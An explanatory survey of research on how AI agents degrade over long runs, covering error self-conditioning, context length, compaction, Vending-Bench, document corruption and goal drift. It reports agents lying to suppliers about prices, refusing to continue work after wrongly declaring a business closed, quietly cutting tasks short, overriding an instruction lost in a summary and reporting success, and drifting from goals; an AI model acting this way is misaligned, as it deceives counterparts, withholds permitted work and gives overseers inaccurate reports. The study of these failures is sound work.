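In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models writing long texts. As the models went on, they paid less attention to the original prompt and began to repeat themselves. The researchers call this cognitive fatigue and combine its signs into an index. But the models had only 1 to 13 billion weights and were writing continuous text, without tools or results to correct them.

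### Declines on other tasks

Mittal's experiment, with 10,664 runs, is the largest to report accuracy within runs. In the longer jobs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. The models were all small or old. They included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and open models with as few as 1.2 billion weights.

Mittal does not say whether a step counts as correct when the agent handles it properly but starts from its own earlier wrong result. If such steps count as wrong, measured accuracy can fall even when the agent's error rate stays constant. For example, if every step after the first error counts as wrong, an agent with a constant 2% chance of error per step that never repairs its errors would average 90% accuracy in the first ten steps of a 30-step job and 60% in the last ten, a bigger drop than Mittal's. Mittal's agents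 typically made their first error about a third of the way through a run and rarely recovered. Carried-over errors could therefore account for much of the reported decline, though the agents may also have made more errors per step as the run went on.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by scoring the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records in a row. For each record, it had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its context.

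The counter never failed in 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every stretch of the run, although the data do not rule out a modest rise. Duplicate recognition got much worse, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. A second computer gave nearly the same result. The counts below come from 20 runs on the first computer.

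| Part of the task | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the counter | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 4,000 |
| Spotting a code seen 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Spotting a code seen 150 or 300 steps earlier | none in this half | 28 of 160 |
| Recognising that a code is new | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

Part of the decline was built into the test, because codes can repeat 300 steps apart only once the run is at least that long. At any given distance, the model spotted duplicates as well late in the run as early on. The model also increasingly mistook new codes for old ones, even though the instruction and the form of the record had not changed, because there were many more old codes to confuse a new one with. General weariness should also have affected the counter and the detection of nearby duplicates.

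Serval also tested how a single error persists. Around step 100, the experimenters added 10 to the counter in the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. The model still added one correctly at each later step, so scoring each update would count one error, while scoring the counter's value would count about a hundred. When each new record came with a reminder of the true value, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

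The counter was also sensitive to irrelevant text. When Serval placed a block of it before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding were little affected. A single score for the whole step would have hidden both results.

### When it helps to cut the record

If old mistakes cause new ones, removing the older part of the record should help, but two similar tests gave opposite results. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer the model lasted. In Mittal's test, success fell faster with a shortened history. Each doubling of a job's length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.50, compared with about 0.64 with the full history. From 2 to 32 steps, the odds fell to about a sixteenth of their starting value with the shortened history and about a sixth with the full one.

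A likely explanation is that the tasks needed different amounts of the past. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, make this idea exact. Two histories are equivalent if they call for the same answers from here on, whatever comes next. If the possible histories fall into *N* groups that an agent must be able to tell apart, it needs to keep at least

log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits

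of information about the past. In the running-sum task, only the current total matters. After 100 turns it lies somewhere between −9,900 and 9,900, which makes 19,801 possibilities and so less than 15 bits, however the agent arrived there. An agent that has to remember sixteen separate numbers from −99 to 99, because a later step may ask for any of them, needs about 122 bits.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the consequences on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. In a task where models stored values and later had to recall any of them, accuracy was 99.7% with the last sixteen results in view and 9.2% with only the last two. In a related task, they restored the needed result to steps that had lost it, which raised accuracy on those steps to 100%. Accuracy was 0% when they added an irrelevant value of the same length instead, and 11.3% when they added nothing. The models could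 do the operation and had failed only because the input was missing.

A missing result can also make a model seem to get gradually worse as wrong answers accumulate. In one 64-step run, Mehrotra and colleagues traced 19 of the 45 errors to missing inputs and the other 26 to later steps that used the wrong results. None came from a new calculation mistake.

For the running sum, a short window removes old errors and extra length while keeping everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues limit the remedy to tasks without long-range dependencies. But in Mittal's account-balance jobs, the last change to an account can lie far outside a short window. Mittal carried a summary of the state forward, but if the summary omits or misstates a balance, the agent can't recalculate it without the original operations. Mittal did not test whether restoring the missing details would repair the damage, so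 this explanation is probable but unproven. The shortened histories removed information along with length, which also weakens Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps matters and the length of the context doesn't.

An agent may need to know about the mistakes in its history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, such as filling in a weekly plan, after they had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. With the history unchanged, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to say that the agent had entered the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%, because the plan still contained the wrong one. When they left the mistake visible and added a note giving the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared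 with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

In the running-sum experiment, the record contained everything relevant to the task, so correcting the history made it accurate. But in the online shop, a bad edit stays in the code even after the scaffold deletes every mention of it from the history. An agent that can't see that it made the edit may waste hours looking for the cause of the problem, or may not look for it at all.

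### Evidence from newer agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the running-sum experiment, with its edited histories, on the leading models of 2026. Pakhomov and colleagues used recent models, but the models that took over were not the ones that had made the mistakes, so the experiment does not show how strongly GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 is affected by its own errors. The other evidence on recent agents comes from realistic tasks, in which later steps may be harder or easier than earlier ones.

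Some evidence suggests little decline. On hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% after 100 steps and 76.5% after 200. Its efficiency, a measure of progress relative to the steps taken, was 1.06% with a limit of 100 steps and 1.08% with a limit of 200. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 frontier models on 77 command-line tasks, also found that many runs were still improving late in the run, including some that never finished. But a large share of the total cost went to the final hour of runs that failed.

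Comparisons between short and long tasks give a less favourable picture, though they can't show when in a run the agents began to do worse. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that would take people from under five minutes to over two hours. Average partial credit in software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.71. If working longer were enough to make agents worse, scores should have dropped clearly in both fields. But they also note that the number of agent steps per hour of human work can differ greatly between fields, so the long document tasks may not have required long runs.

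Counting the steps an agent takes creates a different problem, because failure can make a run longer, as when an agent tries the same broken command fifty times. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, and extended tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together. Agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models failed more often as this minimum rose, and planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of the failures. The longer tasks also demanded more planning, so the result doesn't by itself show that agents got worse during a run.

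### Rising errors and a falling hazard

The studies that found these declines measure something different from the Weibull studies, in which the hazard fell as tasks got longer, so their results don't necessarily conflict. If the first error ends the run, a run still under way has no errors in its record, so self-conditioning can't raise the hazard. Self-conditioning matters only when an agent keeps working after early mistakes that remain in its record.

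In Serval's data, errors in duplicate recognition rose even among steps with no earlier error of any kind in the record, from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half to 5 in 385 in the second. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, but five errors are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the late steps included the harder long-distance repeats.

Pooling can also hide a rise in the hazard. In the earlier example, a thousand easy runs and a thousand hard ones started with hazards of 0.1 and 1.0 per hour. If each hazard now grows by a tenth of its starting value every hour, it will be 50% higher after five hours. But only 535 easy runs and 2 hard ones will still be going, so the pooled hazard will have fallen from 0.55 to about 0.15 per hour.

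A small version of this pattern may have appeared in Serval's test of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Of its 20 runs, 5 made an error within the first 25 steps, while 6 made none in all 400. The pooled hazard was about 1.1% per step in the first 25 steps and 0.24% after that. Some sequences of records may have been difficult from the start.

Agents can also correct their errors in real tasks, whereas a model doing the running-sum task gets no feedback when its total is wrong. An agent could make more errors per step in its fifth hour than in its first and still be no more likely to fail, if it corrects the extra ones.

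If the hazard within each task rises, the pooled hazard should eventually rise too, once only the easier runs are left. In the example, it is back up to 0.20 by the tenth hour. A Weibull curve could not show this reversal, because its hazard never changes direction.

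## What happens as an agent's context window fills?

By step 130 of work on the discount bug, the agent's record is about ten times as long as it was at step 12, but it still fits in the window of 200,000 tokens, so the model receives all of it. In tests since 2023, models have usually done worse with longer text, often long before the window was full and in some cases even when the extra text was blank. The models of 2026 show much less of this weakness on the standard tests. When the record reaches the window's limit, the agent has a different problem, because the scaffold must remove some of the record.

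### Why extra text can hurt

To produce each new token, a language model weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance, a process called attention. It gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token carries the fact the model needs, and its score is higher by a margin *m* than the scores of *n* irrelevant tokens. Its share of the attention is then

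e<sup>*m*</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*m*</sup> + *n*).

With a margin of 10, the share is 92% among 2,000 irrelevant tokens, 52% among 20,000 and 10% among 200,000. At 200,000, each irrelevant token gets almost no weight, but together they take 90% of it. The margin has to grow by 2.3 each time the text gets ten times longer to keep the share steady. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn large margins, so the formula describes a tendency and can't be used to predict when a model will fail.

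Some irrelevant tokens also score nearly as high as the right one. After a few hours, an agent's record may contain five versions of the same function and a dozen test reports that differ by a line. The outdated versions match the model's query almost as well as the current one, so they interfere with it, much as the old codes seem to have done in Serval's experiment.

The distance between a question and the fact needed to answer it also matters. A model learns to connect the two during training, but very long documents are much rarer in training than short ones, so few examples involve a distance of 150,000 tokens. Developers can even extend a window beyond the lengths a model was built for. A method called YaRN, for example, extends the window of some Qwen models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072.

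### From the middle of the text to all of it

The effect of position was the first to become widely known. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse with the answer in the middle of a long stack than with no documents at all.

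Two years later, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes a database that finds relevant text for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but it designed the experiment carefully. The experimenters hid a sentence in essays or scientific papers, asked a question that the sentence answered, and tested eight lengths of surrounding text. The question and answer stayed the same, so the problem itself got no harder as the text grew.

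Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the answer had less wording and meaning in common. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence recommended writing every week. A single decoy, such as similar advice from a college professor, reduced accuracy. Four decoys reduced it further, and the loss grew with the length of the text. Moving the hidden sentence among eleven positions made no notable difference, so the difficulty Liu and colleagues found with information in the middle of a text had either faded in newer models or didn't arise in this task.

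Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered every question once from the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once from an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. All the model families did much better with the extract. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. Some of the gap came from caution. For example, when asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates, although it did.

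In a third experiment, the models only had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Every model got worse as the list, and therefore the output, grew longer. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote "I need to take a break", then wrote about going to the beach. This may be stray text from a model that had lost its place in the list rather than a sign of weariness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of hyphens and part of what looks like a news site's web address in the same experiment.

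The chat experiment doesn't show whether a model given the full history fails at finding the relevant passages or at reasoning about them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In a separate run, they asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the facts and the question word for word.

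With 30,000 tokens in its context, Llama could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across tasks, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% at input lengths well within the models' advertised context windows.

Next, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one problem, *x*1 is 100, *x*2 equals *x*1, and *x*3 is *x*2 plus 46. Without padding, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces added, it correctly worked out that *x*2 was 100, but three lines later wrote that it didn't have the value of *x*2.

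Finally, they masked the filler, which forces the model to give it no attention at all. The inserted tokens then do nothing except increase the distance between the facts and the question. Llama still got worse:

| Llama's accuracy by task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of fifty listed numbers | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
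| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |

The masked tokens receive no weight, so neither thinly spread attention nor interference can explain these losses. The remaining candidate is the distance between the facts and the question, and Du and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training on long distances. But distance can't explain all of the loss. When the researchers put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts and question were side by side, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

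Most of the loss from length was also easy to reverse. When Mistral first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt, its score on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. A little of that gain came from the copying itself, which also raised the score without filler from 70.6% to 76.2%.

Larger models did much better even then. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the listed numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini gained 6. The paper also shows Claude losing 68 points on multiple-choice questions, but its Claude results are hard to trust because two rows for different tasks contain the same figures.

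### How much of the effect is left in 2026?

By early 2026, several companies were selling models with context windows of a million tokens. How much of that window a model can use depends on the task. Developers mostly report results from two tests.

One is an eight-needle test, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third. An agent does something similar when it looks for the test report that followed its third edit. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, found that models with the same advertised window scored very differently. At or near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had looked almost flawless, partly because nobody could test it beyond its 256,000-token window.

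Six months later, OpenAI's best model had closed most of this gap. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 100% for conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for those of 512,000 to a million. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In a blog post on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

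That is a fair reading for finding things, but even at that score, errors can add up over a long run. If an agent had a 96.3% chance of getting each lookup right and couldn't check the results, it would get twenty lookups all right only 47% of the time. In practice it can often check, for example by opening the file again.

The other test, GraphWalks, requires more than finding information. The context holds a long list of links between points with meaningless names. In the easier version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder version, it has to name every point a certain number of links away from a starting point, so a mistake early in the chain can make later steps wrong. Anthropic published the scores below in June 2026 with its model Mythos 5. They run from 0 to 100, and both missed points and wrong ones lower the score.

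| Model | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million | Chains of links, 256,000 | Chains of links, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

When the GraphWalks text grew fourfold, Mythos 5's score fell by 2.5 points on direct links and by nearly 12 on chains. Length alone can't explain the whole drop because, as Chroma pointed out, a longer GraphWalks text describes a bigger network, which makes the problem harder. The result on direct links is therefore the better guide to how length alone affects Mythos 5, though that task also has more links to search in a longer text.

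Usable length thus depends on both the model and the task. If an employer required a score of at least 90, Mythos 5 would pass at a million tokens on direct links but only at 256,000 on chains. GPT-5.5 would barely pass at 256,000 on direct links and would fail on chains at both lengths.

None of these scores comes from repeating the experiment that best isolated the effect of length. Du and colleagues showed that a model can find every fact and still reason worse with a longer input, but their blank-space and masking tests covered only models that are now old. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 suggest that the effect shrinks in stronger models. It is unknown whether any of it remains at 500,000 tokens in a model such as Astra.

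Evidence on agents themselves is older and looks worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks embedded in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the window. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, and rarely because they couldn't find a fact.

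Developers have started to replace the artificial tests with long pieces of real work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports only one benchmark of long-context ability, in which the agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in runs that used up to the full million tokens. This task is closer to what users care about, but the card doesn't compare short runs with long ones, so it can't show whether the work got worse as the window filled.

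### What goes when the window is full

After 132 steps, the discount-bug agent has filled its context window. The scaffold could drop the oldest steps, which takes little compute but erases whatever the agent learned in them. More often, it compacts the record into a summary. A 5,000-token summary would replace about 198,000 tokens of work, a reduction of roughly forty to one, and leave room for another 128 steps.

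A scaffold may compact the record long before the context window is full. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on finding obscure facts on the web, it set compaction to start at 200,000 tokens, although the model's window held a million. One reason is cost, since the model processes the whole record at each step. For the discount bug, 665 steps would fill a million-token window, and the model would process about 330 million tokens in total. With compaction at 200,000, it would process about 66 million over the same number of steps. Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, so the real saving is smaller.

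The summary may leave out something that matters later. Suppose the programmer had asked the agent to fix the total but not to change the table of past orders, because the accounting software reads it. The agent works on the pricing code for 132 steps and has no reason to change that table. The scaffold then prompts the model for a summary. The model lists the bug, the files it has edited, the tests that still fail and its next idea, but it omits the instruction about the table, which hasn't affected the work so far.

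At step 150 the agent finds that one remaining test fails because some past orders were saved with the wrong total. The quickest fix is to recalculate those totals in the table, and nothing in the agent's context forbids this, so it does. The test passes and the agent reports in good faith that the bug is gone, but the next morning the company's accounts don't balance.

A prohibition is especially easy to lose in this way, because obeying it leaves no trace in the record. The model also has to select what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the job will require. A scaffold can reduce the risk by carrying over the original request word for word, but that doesn't protect a condition the programmer adds at step 40. Agents can also lose instructions without compaction. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original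 request or its constraints.

Repeated compaction adds to the risk, since each new summary draws on the last one. If a condition has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 63% chance of surviving nine and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Fifty compactions is plausible, since Anthropic's web-search test allowed 10 million tokens per question, enough to fill a 200,000-token window fifty times if each token counts once. The true odds are probably better than these, because a condition clearly marked as a rule in one summary is likely to be copied into the next.

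There is little good data on how much information compaction loses in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves, but it gives no rate of loss. It now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the web-search questions with compaction switched on, so summaries can preserve enough for that kind of work. But an agent searching for one fact needs to remember little more than the question, the promising leads and the dead ends. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the loss can be far worse when a task depends on exact details, but they cut the record off instead of summarising it, so they give no figure for a well-written summary.

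A direct test would be simple to run. An experimenter could state a few conditions at the start of a long task, force several compactions, and then count how many conditions remain in the summary and how many the agent still follows.

### Stopping before the limit

An agent can also do worse because it acts as though its window were nearly full. Cognition described this behavior, which it called "context anxiety", in September 2025 after rebuilding its programming agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. It took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it seemed to judge that its window was almost full, even if it had plenty of room.

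Cognition's remedy also helps to identify the cause. Its engineers gave the model a window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. The model was working with no less text than before but appeared to have more room, so length alone can't explain the earlier behaviour. This is an engineering anecdote without failure rates, but it separates the effect of text length from the effect of apparent room, which isn't possible with the tests of long contexts.

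Anthropic's engineers saw the same habit in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction didn't stop it, so they cleared the context and handed the job to a fresh instance. The habit had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and they removed the resets. There is less evidence about the 2026 models. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, which would be hard for a model that rushed to finish at every apparent limit. However, the company gives no count of runs that ended early.

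Training rewards could explain this "anxiety" more simply than a feeling would. If a run that overflows its window earns no reward, while a hasty finish earns some, training will favour the hasty finish. A model with that habit would stop early on long jobs even if its work were as good at the last step as at the first.

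## What goes wrong in very long runs, and what goes right?

Over a whole job, an agent faces compounding errors, old mistakes and a filling context window at the same time. It can also lose its goal, its plan or an accurate picture of the situation, even while each action follows sensibly from the last. Researchers call this coherence loss, and a count of wrong steps would miss it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists silent drift, forgotten commitments and self-contradiction as typical forms of coherence loss. It treats the problem as separate from context length, since compaction can fit a very long task into a short window.

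### A simulated vending machine

Some of the strangest examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a job made up of easy tasks. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers through web searches, orders by email, sets prices, and sends a helper agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, choice of products, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold products.

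A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. Most of those tokens probably came from the model rereading its recent history. The scaffold showed it up to 30,000 tokens of that history at each step, and a thousand replies at 25,000 tokens each would add up to 25 million. For anything older, the agent had to rely on notes and a searchable database.

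These scores are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the only person who tried the job, who spent five hours on it. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. All the models' scores varied widely from run to run.

The breakdowns usually began with a small mistake about delivery times. The agent told its helper to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a wholesaler's email, but the goods often came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited or checked the storage room again, but in one run Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI, and it then refused every prompt to carry on. In o3-mini's worst run, it began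 describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Agents rarely recovered from such episodes, though a few did. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote hundreds of messages insisting that its business was dead, then noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Sonnet's most dramatic collapse, its dispute with the FBI, came in its shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days. Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average, so this collapse began early. It started with a misunderstanding that could have happened in any week.

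Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents broke down when their 30,000-token history filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history became full. The correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that a growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its history was full, that correlation rises to 0.81 across the other eight models. Even the higher figure would be weak evidence, because an agent that does less each day takes more days both to fill its history and to run out of messages.

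Their other evidence is better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its history was full. The cap of 30,000 tokens was far below the models' own limits, which ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. When Backlund and Petersson varied the cap for GPT-4o mini, the agent did worse with a longer history. Missing information could still have hurt the agents, since each new message pushed out an old one once the history was full.

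### Newer agents in the same business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and harder version of the original *Vending-Bench*. The agent runs the vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is now its bank balance at the end of the year. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

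In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

Andon Labs reports that the best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the original test, the leading models' daily tool use dropped sharply after about 120 days, partly because some runs had ended by then. Results also vary less between runs. Astra's average, for example, has a margin of $1,074 either way, or about 7%.

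The newer agents' problems involve dishonesty rather than incoherence. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had actually paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged those amounts. On day 303, Grok 4.7 misquoted one wholesaler's price to another. Both agents were still bargaining for lower prices more than halfway through the year, and Opus 5.5 was working from an accurate list of what it had paid.

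Agents lower in the ranking may still break down. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35, although the balance alone doesn't show whether it broke down or simply bought badly. Low scores can have other causes too. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. It had recognised the test, suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

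An agent can work steadily and still earn much less than a strong strategy could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Astra made about a quarter of that. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 from what the simulation allows, and nobody has earned it.

### Twenty edits to one document

Damage to a document lasts until somebody notices it. Press reports of a 2026 Microsoft study, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville), said that AI models lose about 25% of a document's content over twenty delegated edits, and that Python programming is the only one of 52 fields of work ready for such delegation. Both figures come from the paper, but they need some explanation.

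The researchers used edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original. Ten such round trips make twenty edits. The documents were real, about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the task didn't need. A separate program for each field compared the meaning of the result with that of the original. For a recipe, the program deducts many points if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but none if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

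The 25% loss is the average for the three strongest of the 19 models tested. After twenty edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The top three mostly got content wrong rather than leaving it out, so "lost" is slightly misleading.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready in a field if it scores at least 98 after twenty edits. Python was the only field in which most models passed (17 of 19). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed in 11 of the 52 fields.

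The experiment also differs from a long run in that every edit went to a fresh instance, which received only the current files and one instruction. No history built up to fill the context window, so all the decline came from damage carried forward in the document.

The damage slowed down over time. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip. If it had lost the same share each time, it would have kept about 56% after ten round trips, but it kept 71.5%. Perhaps the parts the model handled worst went wrong first. The slowdown continued when Laban and colleagues extended the test to a hundred edits, but GPT-5.4 still fell below 60%.

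About 80% of the total loss came from large single failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its twenty-edit sequences. Its score of 80.9 is therefore an average of many documents that came through almost intact and others that were badly damaged, and a manager who checked a few of the good ones could easily conclude that all the documents were fine.

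Larger documents lowered scores more as the number of edits grew. Each extra thousand tokens in the document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after twenty.

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the changed files directly and could not run code or compare versions. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic scaffold with file and code tools, the models scored 6 points lower on average than without it. The researchers note that the scaffold was not state of the art, so better ones may preserve documents much better. Newer models probably do too, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, while the tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7.

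### Undoing a correct repair

Researchers can see more closely how an agent loses good work when it is fixing software bugs, because they can compare every edit with a repair known to be correct. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by agents built on seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. Columbia University's DAPLab presents the project on its own page (DAPLab, *Coherence Collapse*, 2026), though the paper lists AWS AI Labs and Monash University as the affiliations.

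On two of the three scaffolds, 60–69% of the stronger models' failures came after the agent had already edited the right functions, so trouble finding the bug in a large body of code doesn't explain most of them. Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures of this kind on one scaffold. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or wrecked its progress, which they call coherence collapse.

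Usually the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In another 97 cases, it made an edit that resembled the correct repair and later overwrote or broke it. Only 30 of those 97 edits matched the repair exactly or nearly so. In five runs, the agent produced exactly the right repair and then destroyed it. When the researchers resubmitted those five edits, all of them passed the full set of tests.

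Collapses made up 21.7% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest. Some of that rise may be because collapses make runs longer, since every rewrite adds steps. Overwriting a nearly correct repair, which takes only one bad edit, was equally common in short and long runs. If each additional step carried the same risk of ruining a good edit, such overwriting should have been more common in long runs.

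An agent sometimes shows a warning sign before it goes wrong. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes runs in which a coding agent states a conflict in its reasoning and then acts as if it had resolved it. The agent fixing the online shop might write that recalculating past orders would break the programmer's rule, and then recalculate them without asking anyone or finding another way. Someone monitoring the run could spot this pattern without knowing how to fix the bug.

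### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can also abandon its goal while the instruction is still in its context. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) studied this with a simulated trading job. The agent received one goal in its initial instructions, then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. The researchers counted both investments that went against the original goal and failures to sell holdings that conflicted with it, so an agent could drift by doing nothing. What the agent said about its goal did not affect the score.

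Every model drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context got longer, agents tended more to continue the patterns in it, and this tendency was associated with drift. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent copies its earlier choices instead of its wrong sums. An agent that has spent fifty steps buying for one purpose may keep buying for that purpose after its goal has changed.

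These models are now old, and the results of Vending-Bench 2 suggest that newer ones can keep to a simple goal for thousands of steps. But "make as much money as possible" is an easy goal to keep to because every sale and bill is a reminder of it, while the programmer's rule about the table of past orders had no such reminders.

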